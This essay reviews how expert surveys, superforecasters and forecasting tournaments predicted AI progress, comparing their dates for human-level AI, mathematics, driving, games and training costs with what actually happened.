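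The medians also leave out everyone who answered "never". Only seven people did so at the 50% level, so including them would hardly change that median. At the 90% level 28 people did, and counting their answers as later than any date would move the median to about the 60th percentile of the dates given, some way after 2075.

A more serious problem is that most people did not reply. Of the 100 most-cited authors, 29 answered, and about half of those thought AI was at least 50% likely before 2050. Based on the survey alone, the number of the 100 who held that view could be anywhere from about 15, if none of the other 71 did, to about 85, if all of them did.

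Sceptics may have been especially unlikely to respond. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose 1965 report had criticised early AI research, called the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time" and declined to take part. To check whether sceptics were underrepresented, Müller and Bostrom randomly chose 28 non-respondents from two of the groups and pressed them to answer, and three did. The two from the most-cited group gave earlier dates than was typical there, while the third gave a 50% date 55 years later than the philosophy conference's median. Müller and Bostrom acknowledge that three replies are too few to settle the question.

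The four groups agreed closely on when the chance would reach 10%, with medians between 2020 and 2024. Grace (2015) notes in *A summary of AI surveys* that surveys from different years also agreed, and suspects that the agreement mostly reflects people talking to one another and hearing the same famous predictions. If so, the four groups' similar dates are much less convincing than four independent estimates would be.

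The groups disagreed more about what would happen next. Asked to assume that such a machine existed, the most-cited authors gave a median 50% chance that machines far better than every human in most professions would follow within 30 years, while the general AI group gave 90%. The groups also differed on whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software). In the general AI group, 46% chose it as one of the approaches likely to contribute most, but none of the most-cited authors did.

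Few respondents of any kind accurately predicted how progress would come about. They could choose as many approaches as they liked, and the most popular was cognitive science, with 48%. Fewer chose artificial neural networks (40%), faster hardware (37%) or large datasets (36%), all of which today's leading systems rely on.

### How fast researchers thought the field was moving

Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, thought it better to ask researchers about the past than the future. In 2012 he began asking people with about twenty years' experience how much of the distance to human-level ability their subfield had covered in that time, and whether progress had sped up. At a conference on probability in AI, he guessed 5 to 10% with no acceleration, and the few colleagues he asked roughly agreed (*AI Progress Estimate*). Later that year Melanie Mitchell said 5%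 for reasoning by analogy and Murray Shanahan said 10% for knowledge representation, also without acceleration.

If a subfield has covered a fraction f of the distance in 20 years and continues at the same speed, the time remaining is:

20 × (1 − f) / f years

That gives 180 years for 10% and 380 years for 5%. Hanson concluded more loosely that it would take at least a century and perhaps many centuries. Both estimates are far later than almost any date researchers gave when asked directly.

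The calculation assumes a constant speed. If the distance covered instead doubled every two years, a field that had reached 10% would need only 3.3 more doublings, or about seven years. The answers from 2012 gave Hanson some reason to assume a constant speed, since nobody reported acceleration. But he kept adding replies, and from 2014 several people reported acceleration. In 2016 Henry Kautz said that progress in language had clearly sped up over the previous five years, and Jeff Legault said the same of robotics. Others still saw a slowdown in their own areas.

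The percentages were rough. In 2013 Claire Cardie estimated that natural language processing had come 20% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, but three years later Kautz estimated 10% for language. At a constant speed, Cardie's estimate implies human-level language ability in about 2093, which looks much too late now that language models can write, translate and answer questions on almost any subject. This kind of extrapolation doesn't work for some other subfields. Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems, such as timetabling, had passed human ability twenty years earlier.

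The leaders of the field also thought progress was slow. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975. The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), drew a sharp contrast between the two meetings in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The biologists had to deal urgently with a fast-moving technology, whereas AI scientists openly described their field's progress as "somewhat disappointing in its pace".

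The panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, of a "coming singularity" and of people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The group that studied these questions suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely, and wanted more research on understanding and checking how complex systems behave. The interim report gave no date for human-level AI, so the panel's view can't count as a forecast that proved too slow. A member could have expected human-level AI by 2040 and still doubted that it would then rapidly improve itself.

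In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a later talk, Selman recalled that the panel had felt no great urgency, but said that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. The main reason was that machine perception had finally begun to work. Müller and Bostrom conducted their survey in the middle of this change, so the same researchers might have given different dates a few years earlier or later.

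### The 95 published forecasts and the misread column

The best-known argument that AI experts have no special insight into timelines comes from *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which analysed a database of published forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala had good reasons to expect experts to do badly. Research on expertise suggests that people judge best when they repeat similar tasks and quickly learn whether they were right, but forecasters of human-level AI do neither.

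Armstrong reduced each of 95 forecasts to one date, using the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range. The dates varied widely, often by fifty years. He and Sotala also tested the joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. The data didn't support it, since only 12 of the 55 forecasts they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. They did find a cluster of dates about twenty years ahead, with 21 of 62 expert forecasts (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39%) in the 16-to-25-year range. They concluded that expertise added nothing to the forecasts.

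That comparison rested on a mistake. In 2016 Grace explained on the AI Impacts blog that the database had no column separating experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column labelled "expert authority", which recorded how the forecaster had arrived at the date. The label covered unexplained hunches from experts and forecasts by journalists who relied on experts, but not forecasts that experts supported with a model or an argument. As a result, Brad Darrach, who wrote the 1970 Life article about Shakey the robot, counted as an expert, while the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter did not. Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good were in both groups because each had several forecasts in the database.

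Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. Armstrong then compared the forecasts by what the forecasters did for a living:

| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Researchers in general AI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years ahead, and about a third as likely to choose one more than 75 years ahead. Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse". The data don't show which group was more accurate, because most of the dates have not yet passed.

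One explanation for the gap is that expecting AI soon leads people into general AI research. Suppose 100 equally informed researchers make guesses spread evenly from 10 to 100 years. If everyone with a guess below 40 years goes to work on general AI, the median guess will be 25 years in that group and 70 among the others, a difference of 45 years.

*Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a guide to Bostrom's book, compares forecasts made since 2000 and finds that those of general AI researchers resemble the earlier half of other AI researchers' forecasts. One possible reason is that people who expect AI sooner are more likely to work on general AI. The guide estimates that this kind of selection could plausibly shift a group's median by a few decades. But people who work on general AI may also learn something that justifies an earlier date, and the comparison can't rule that out. Other AI researchers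 may also have been biased toward dates that were too late. The guide cites Nils Nilsson, one of the field's pioneers, who said that researchers knew about the failed predictions of the past and tried hard to stay respectable.

The tendency to publish early dates rather than late ones may also have had some effect. When the guide compared similar groups, survey dates were 0 to 23 years later than published ones. This may be why the gap between groups is smaller in Müller and Bostrom's survey, where the median date for general AI researchers was only ten years earlier than for the most-cited authors.

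### Which forecasts look too slow in 2026

Kruel's interviewees gave the earliest median, 2035, but their forecast was the most clearly too late. The event they were asked about was the easiest to achieve, because AI only had to match people roughly, and perhaps unevenly, in four technical fields. AI's recent record in mathematics and software is strong evidence that this has happened. The evidence is weaker for science as a whole, because models still fell short on Epoch AI's own research work. If 2026 counts as the year of arrival, the median was nine years too late.

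This doesn't mean the interviewees were badly wrong, because their forecasts implied that arrival by 2026 was unlikely but possible. A straight line between their 10% and 50% dates gives about a 14% chance of arrival by then.

The other median forecasts can't be judged yet. Müller and Bostrom's definition covers most human professions, many of which involve physical work or dealing with people, and AI can't yet do most of them as well as a typical person. By the same straight-line estimate, the general AI group gave this about a 19% chance by 2026, and the most-cited authors about 13%. The Oxford workshop's definition covers virtually all cognitive tasks, and its median respondent didn't expect even a 10% chance of this until 2028. If progress continues at its recent pace for a few more years, these forecasts will prove too slow.

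None of the median forecasts can be proved too early yet, because the earliest was for 2035. The only forecasts that were clearly too early came from individuals, such as the six AI@50 voters who expected machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence by 2016.

Whether experts' forecasts were too slow therefore depends on which experts and which kind of AI are meant. The case that they were is strongest for the AI@50 audience, where even the 50 people who chose "more than 50 years" will have been too slow if full human-level AI arrives before 2056. It is weakest for the AGI-11 participants, nearly half of whom expected general AI before 2030. No survey asked the most-cited researchers when they expected AI that was good at mathematics and programming but still poor at many ordinary jobs.

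## Which tasks researchers expected too late, and which too early

Most forecasts of human-level AI have not yet resolved, but many forecasts of narrower tasks have. Researchers mostly expected AI to handle text, code and mathematics later than it did, and expected robots and driverless vehicles too early. Several computer games don't fit this pattern.

### Driving and Go before 2016

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that computers would struggle to take over. They argued that computers do well at tasks people can reduce to rules. They found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for turning left across oncoming traffic, because the driver has to take in so much at once.

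In early 2004, the evidence supported doubts about driverless cars. That March, the American defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and the best entrant covered little more than seven miles of a course of about 140 miles. But five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, and in 2010 Google revealed that its test cars had driven 140,000 miles with people on board who could take over. In 2020 its sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area.

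Levy and Murnane gave no date, so nobody can say how many years too pessimistic they were. They were right that writing down the rules would be very hard, but engineers got around this by training much of the software on examples.

Go is a board game with far more possible positions than chess. In 1997, after Deep Blue's victory at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed in an interview with Wired that it would take ten years, adding that he didn't like making predictions. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one in March 2016, about eighty years earlier than Hut had suggested and about eight years earlier than Coulom had guessed.

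Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue's chips, did much better. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum in 2007 that a machine could reach world-champion level at Go within ten years, and it took less than nine. Hsu expected the machine to win by brute-force search, as Deep Blue had, but AlphaGo used neural networks to decide which moves were worth searching. I. J. Good had predicted the right kind of machine in the 1960s, but he expected it much too early.

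### Surveys of human-level AI since 2016

People remember remarks like Hut's because they were striking, so they may not represent what most researchers thought. Surveys give a fairer sample. In 2016 Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, questioned researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They asked most respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked a smaller group when machines could do the same for every occupation. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compared the answers with those from two later surveys that used nearly the same questions:

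| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Every task: 10% chance | Every task: 50% chance | Every occupation: 10% chance | Every occupation: 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and these dates come from fitting a curve to each respondent's answers and averaging the curves. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes a fourth survey, from December 2024, whose question about mathematics is discussed below.

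Most of the people contacted did not reply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field. Senior researchers were also less likely to take part. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), those with over 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the usual rate. This probably affected the dates little, because neither citations nor seniority predicted a respondent's answer in 2016. Where respondents had studied made a much bigger difference. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave a 50% chance within 30 years, while those with degrees from North America gave the same chance within 74 years.

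The date for every task barely moved between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* described the timeline as about eight years shorter, because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. But six of those eight years had simply passed. (The 2022 date was first given as 2059, and later corrections to the analysis moved it to 2060.)

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date moved thirteen years closer. A change in who answered explains little of this. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two held very similar views to the full sample. The most likely cause is the AI released between the surveys, especially ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The surveys can't confirm this because they didn't follow the same people from one year to the next.

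Researchers changed their general outlook more than their forecasts for particular tasks. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, they expected 21 earlier than before and 11 later, and the average date moved by only one year. Part of the difference is because respondents already expected most of the tasks within about ten years, which left less room for a large shift.

### How the wording changed the dates

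The thirteen-year shift is also smaller than the effect of how the question was asked. In 2023, half of the respondents estimated when the chance of machines doing every task would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of this happening within 10, 20 and 40 years. Consistent forecasters would give equivalent answers in both formats, but the first group put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. Both were below the 2022 figure of 37 or 38 years, which combined the two formats, so forecasts probably did move earlier. But the size of the shift is uncertain, because many respondents evidently had no settled forecast.

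The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still. Researchers expected machines to be able to do every occupation 77 years later than every task in 2016, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023. The date for occupations shouldn't be later, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every job.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the two groups answered differently, but they offer several possible reasons. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. They may also have thought more about physical work, or about whether employers would use the machines, although the question concerned only what was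 feasible.

The later dates people gave after thinking about particular jobs could reflect more careful thought, since someone asked about "every task" may picture work at a computer and forget about surgery. They could also come from dwelling on the hardest cases. Adamczewski combined the two questions instead of choosing between them, which gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Quoting only the 2047 date makes researchers' expectations look earlier and more definite than they were.

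### Essays, code and games

The same researchers gave dates for 32 narrower tasks. In Asterisk, Scott Alexander compared their 2016 and 2022 forecasts with what AI had achieved by 2023. The table shows 14 of the tasks. It gives two dates for the 2016 forecasts, one from the average curves that Grace and colleagues published and one from the medians that Alexander used.

| Task | 2016 forecast: average curve | 2016 forecast: Asterisk's median | 2022 forecast: Asterisk's median | When AI achieved it, according to Asterisk |
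|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Recreate a filmed scene from a new angle | 2028 | 2026 | 2027 | 2021 |
| Transcribe accented speech as well as a person | 2024 | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | 2022 | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions using the internet | 2023 | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
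| Answer open-ended factual questions using the internet | 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best players at StarCraft 2 | 2022 | 2020 | 2025 | Not by 2023 |
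| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | 2022 | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' training | 2023 | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

Alexander was impressed by the 2016 forecasts. Their errors were balanced between too early and too late, the date for history essays was exactly right, and only Angry Birds fell outside the respondents' 90% confidence range.

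The forecasts look less accurate when judged by the average curves, which give 2026 for essays, three years too late. AI had achieved ten of the tasks in the table, nine of them before the date on the curve and one on time. The other four were overdue. This count exaggerates the researchers' tendency to expect tasks too late, because many of the dates forecast in 2016 had not yet passed in 2023, and those tasks could not yet be overdue. The curve for assembling any Lego set, for example, reached 50% in 2024.

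The 2022 forecasts were clearly worse. Nine tasks had arrived earlier than respondents expected and none later. The lack of late tasks means little, since the earliest date respondents forecast for any task was 2024. The stronger evidence is that they had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. If all 32 tasks had a 10% chance of arriving that soon, about three would do so on average. Most of the eight depended on the same progress in language models, so they count as fewer than eight independent errors.

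AI had already done some of the tasks. The poker program Pluribus had beaten leading professionals in 2019, but in 2022 the median respondent didn't expect AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. AI had written simple Python algorithms and grouped unfamiliar objects into classes by 2021, but the respondents gave 2025 for both. They may have found it odd to be asked about things AI could already do, and assumed the questions meant something harder. It is also debatable whether Pluribus met the poker milestone, because it never entered the tournament.

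Alexander tested whether the oddness of the questions was to blame by looking at five more tasks. These had not yet been achieved when the respondents answered, so the questions about them were not odd. His judges decided that ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey, achieved all five. The respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suggests that researchers picked a number of years that sounded reasonable: a few for an easy task, five to ten for a moderate one and about fifty for a hard one. If so, their predicted dates should move later as time passes. Between 2016 and 2022 the predicted date for the median task moved three years later, half the six years expected if respondents always gave the same number. This habit did little harm in 2016, when the moderate tasks were several years away, but by 2022 some were only months away. Respondents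 were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would achieve the tasks. The correlation between the predicted and actual orders was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

Another likely reason is that AI researchers specialise. A researcher who works on computer vision may know little about poker programs. Each person was asked about a few randomly chosen tasks, so they often knew little more about a task than a layperson would.

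### The largest error: mathematics

In 2016 the researchers expected mathematics to be among the last of the 32 tasks AI would master. Their averaged forecast was about 2050 for matching the best students in the Putnam competition, a very hard exam for undergraduates, and 2059 for routinely proving new theorems that top journals would publish.

Researchers moved these dates much earlier even before ChatGPT. By Asterisk's medians, the Putnam date moved from 2051 in the 2016 survey to 2027 in the 2022 survey, and the date for publishable theorems moved from 2066 to 2037. The new Putnam date was only slightly too late. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student had scored 90.

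The 2023 survey added a harder question about when AI would be able to solve one of a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics without further help. The list could include the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The average forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving one within 27 years, by 2050. The same respondents expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house ten years sooner, after 17 years.

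In the December 2024 survey, the median forecast for when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, when OpenAI released a solution to the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, so the forecast was about 28 years too late even without the Navier–Stokes result.

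The error is slightly larger under the surveys' definition, which counts a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. By that definition, solving such a problem was feasible by October 2025 at the latest, ten months after respondents answered.

Even with a median of 2054, respondents could have thought the event was possible by 2026. Someone who gave it an equal chance in each remaining year, and a 50% chance of having happened by 2054, would have given it about a 4% chance by September 2026 and 7% by the end of 2027. Todd, who expected faster progress than most forecasters, also gave it 7% by December 2027. He says he had expected a bigger gap between hard problems with known answers, which AI was already learning to solve, and problems that need a new idea.

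Many computer scientists had made a similar assumption for much longer. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier even sceptical colleagues would have agreed to start worrying about AI once it solved Millennium problems, a sign they chose because it seemed so remote. By 2025 some experts thought it less remote. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Even with this easier standard, 2040 is fourteen years after OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution in 2026.

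One plausible reason for the rapid progress is that a computer can check a formal proof. Developers can have a model attempt a huge number of problems and train it on the proofs that pass, without waiting for a mathematician to read each attempt. Researchers who judged the task by how hard it is for people would have missed this advantage.

### Driverless cars, radiology and laundry

Forecasts about driving have been wrong in both directions. In 2012, eight years after Levy and Murnane's book, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years, by 2017. Waymo's public service without drivers began in 2020, in one area. In 2016 Ford promised a fully driverless vehicle for commercial ride services by 2021, but in 2022 it announced that Argo AI, the company it had backed to develop one, would close. By 2025 Waymo was carrying paying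 passengers without a driver in several American cities, but in late 2026 people still do almost all of the world's driving.

Both errors are easier to understand if one separates a first success from widespread use. Sceptics doubted that a machine could drive in traffic at all, and it did so sooner than they expected. But a car that manages 99% of journeys still needs a driver, and the companies underestimated how long it would take to make the cars safe in rare situations, win over regulators and expand from one city to another.

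The researchers surveyed in 2016 were more cautious than the companies. They gave a 50% chance that machines could drive trucks better and more cheaply than people by 2027. Aurora, an American company, began hauling freight without a driver on a Texas highway in 2025, but soon put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request. The forecast date is still a year away, and the forecast concerns what is feasible, so a lack of driverless trucks on most roads wouldn't by itself prove it wrong.

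In radiology, one forecast came too early because it treated a single task as the whole job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores prominent predictions, marks this one as missed. In May 2025 Steve Lohr reported in the New York Times that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told him that the forecast had been about analysing images and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures, which gives some support to the survey respondents who set later dates for automating occupations than for automating tasks.

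Laundry is the clearest case of a survey forecast that was too early. Respondents in 2016 expected, on average, that by 2022 a robot would be able to fold clothes as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee. No robot could do so by then. Respondents in 2022 expected it by 2027, again about five years away. Robots have since folded laundry in public demonstrations, including one by Physical Intelligence in 2024, but more slowly than a shop employee.

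Cloth lies differently each time a robot has to fold it, and developers can't download millions of examples of folding as they can with text. This may be why progress in language and code didn't carry over quickly to this task. Researchers in 2016 had some warning, because Hans Moravec had pointed out in the 1980s that it is easier to make computers perform some adult intellectual tasks than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old child.

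A lack of suitable training data may also explain why forecasts for some of the games were too early. The Atari task allowed only 20 minutes of practice, which ruled out the long training runs behind most of AI's successes. The StarCraft task required a program to play from video of the screen, as a person does, while DeepMind's strongest StarCraft program received information directly from the game. Angry Birds had no such restriction, but perhaps few well-funded laboratories tried very hard to win at it. If so, the task may have been feasible without anyone proving it. Lack of effort doesn't explain the delay in driverless cars, on which companies have spent billions of dollars.

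In 2016, AI researchers' median forecast for the automation of their own job was 80 to 124 years away, depending on where they had studied, compared with 31 to 46 years for surgery and 10 to 13 for truck driving. In 2023, when researchers were asked to name an occupation likely to be among the last automated, they chose computer and mathematical jobs more often than any other category. These forecasts are still unresolved, because AI can't yet do all of a researcher's job. But AI now writes much of the code and proves theorems that most AI researchers couldn't, while few trucks run without a driver.

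## Experts, superforecasters and company leaders compared since 2019

The surveys of AI researchers offered no reward for accuracy, and other kinds of forecaster did not answer the same questions. Forecasting tournaments allow a fairer comparison. Participants give probabilities for events with a fixed date, and the organisers score everyone, so nobody can pick out the successful forecasters afterwards and ignore the rest.

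Scoring forecasts also shows who forecasts well in general. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a tournament that the American intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015, in which some participants clearly beat simple baselines. Philip Tetlock and his colleagues called the best of them superforecasters. Most of the tournament's questions were about geopolitics over the next year or so, and it was unclear whether the superforecasters' skill would carry over to AI.

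### The Metaculus questions of 2019

In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid for 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus, with prize money for the forecasters. Some questions were about events six months away and others about events more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) tested whether the site's combined forecasts had underestimated or overestimated the speed of AI progress.

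For each question, Prieto found where the true value fell within the forecast distribution. If forecasters don't tend to guess too high or too low, the true value should fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution 10% of the time, in the lower half 50% of the time, and so on. The 69 questions together fit this pattern, as far as such a small sample can show. But that overall result combined two opposite errors. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, though that could easily be chance.

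The benchmark result is the most relevant to AI timelines. Prieto doubted that some of the other questions had much to do with AI progress, since the world's top 500 supercomputers mostly run scientific simulations and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines.

Metaculus forecasts about AI were only modestly accurate. On the site's score for numerical questions, higher is better, and a forecaster who spreads the probability evenly over the whole range gets zero. The AI forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site, and about 30% of them scored below zero. They were no less accurate on longer-term questions. Most of the AI questions came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after it, so the scores are weak evidence of how well people forecast the years that followed.

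### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with $5,000 in prizes for each question. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. Steinhardt (2022) describes the first results in *AI Forecasting One Year In*.

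The biggest surprise was MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The best score in 2021 was 6.9%. Forecasters predicted 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025, but Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, forecasters predicted 57% and the best model scored 68%. They had considered both results extremely unlikely. Models also improved somewhat faster than forecasters expected at recognising actions on video, but somewhat more slowly at recognising images altered to fool them.

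Google published its MATH result on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier, the record was still about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high. But the forecasters had also expected a score of 50% to take until 2025, which was about three years too late regardless of when the contest ended.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters were not very good. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty they could express, and some complained about it. As a check, he had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, to forecast the 2026 MATH score without that limit. They gave roughly a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026. Google's model reached 50.3% in 2022.

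AI researchers would probably have done even worse. Steinhardt was surprised by how high the 2025 forecast for MATH was, and he thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. When his group released the benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. But this evidence is informal, because researchers had not registered forecasts in advance.

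Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023 and did much better, as he reported in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*. The true MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the true MMLU score at the 66th, so neither was a surprise. He had also identified most of the reasons for the improvement, although he forgot that larger models would train on more data. Metaculus users did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters were badly wrong about MMLU for a second year. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two published methods would already have given about 74%.

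People sometimes overstate these results slightly by describing them as a failure of superforecasters followed by an improvement among researchers. The contest drew on Hypermind's own forecasters, and one of them, Eli Lifland, pointed out that he was not a superforecaster in the strict sense. The evidence that researchers improved comes from Steinhardt's two forecasts and a few AI specialists in a larger tournament held in 2022.

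### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants forecast on their own at first, then joined teams that discussed the questions and tried to persuade one another. They included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to the institute's announcement of the results and a post by Bridget Williams. Some summaries, including *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), swap the two numbers. Many of the experts specialised in nuclear war, pandemics or climate change rather than AI.

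By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four concerned what AI could do, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
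| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts' errors on the three benchmarks were fairly ordinary, since events with a 25% chance are not rare. The olympiad result surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters much more.

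The experts gave these outcomes between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The four questions are far from independent, since all of them depended on language models improving quickly. If they were independent, the ratios would multiply, and the results would favor the experts by a factor of about 65. If they amount to little more than a single test, the factor is closer to three. That is still a good reason to trust the experts more on AI benchmarks, but it doesn't show that superforecasters have nothing to contribute.

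Some of the superforecasters' early answers suggest that they had not kept up with the field. In their first forecasts for the MATH benchmark, made around July 2022, they gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% by 2024, although Google's model had just reached 50.3%. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, after some participants had read about Steinhardt's contest. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have looked better at first only because they heard about Google's result in time.

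#### Training costs

Both groups' forecasts of the cost of training AI were much less accurate. The superforecasters' median for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Hadshar (2023) reported in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that a run had already exceeded this. By October 2024, Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* had resolved at $178 million for its first year, about five times the superforecasters' figure. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, superforecasters and experts had expected the most expensive run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. The actual cost therefore reached the top of that range at least six years early.

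*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* shows that participants expected spending on training runs to grow much more slowly than it had in the past. Many estimated the current cost of a run and added a modest amount. Cotra, who worked on AI forecasting at Open Philanthropy, instead asked how much companies would be willing to pay for a very valuable model. In 2020 she forecast a $1 billion training run by 2025, nearly thirty times the superforecasters' median for 2024, although she became less confident in this forecast in 2022.

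Discussion made the experts' forecasts worse. A reader noted under the Planned Obsolescence post that the experts had started with much higher figures for 2030 and lowered them after talking to the other participants, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little. A panel's agreed figure can be less accurate than some members' initial views, particularly if those members defer to colleagues with a better general record.

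#### The opposite error on climate technology

Across all the resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts working in their own field were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

The experts lost much of their advantage on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress and the experts expected more than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

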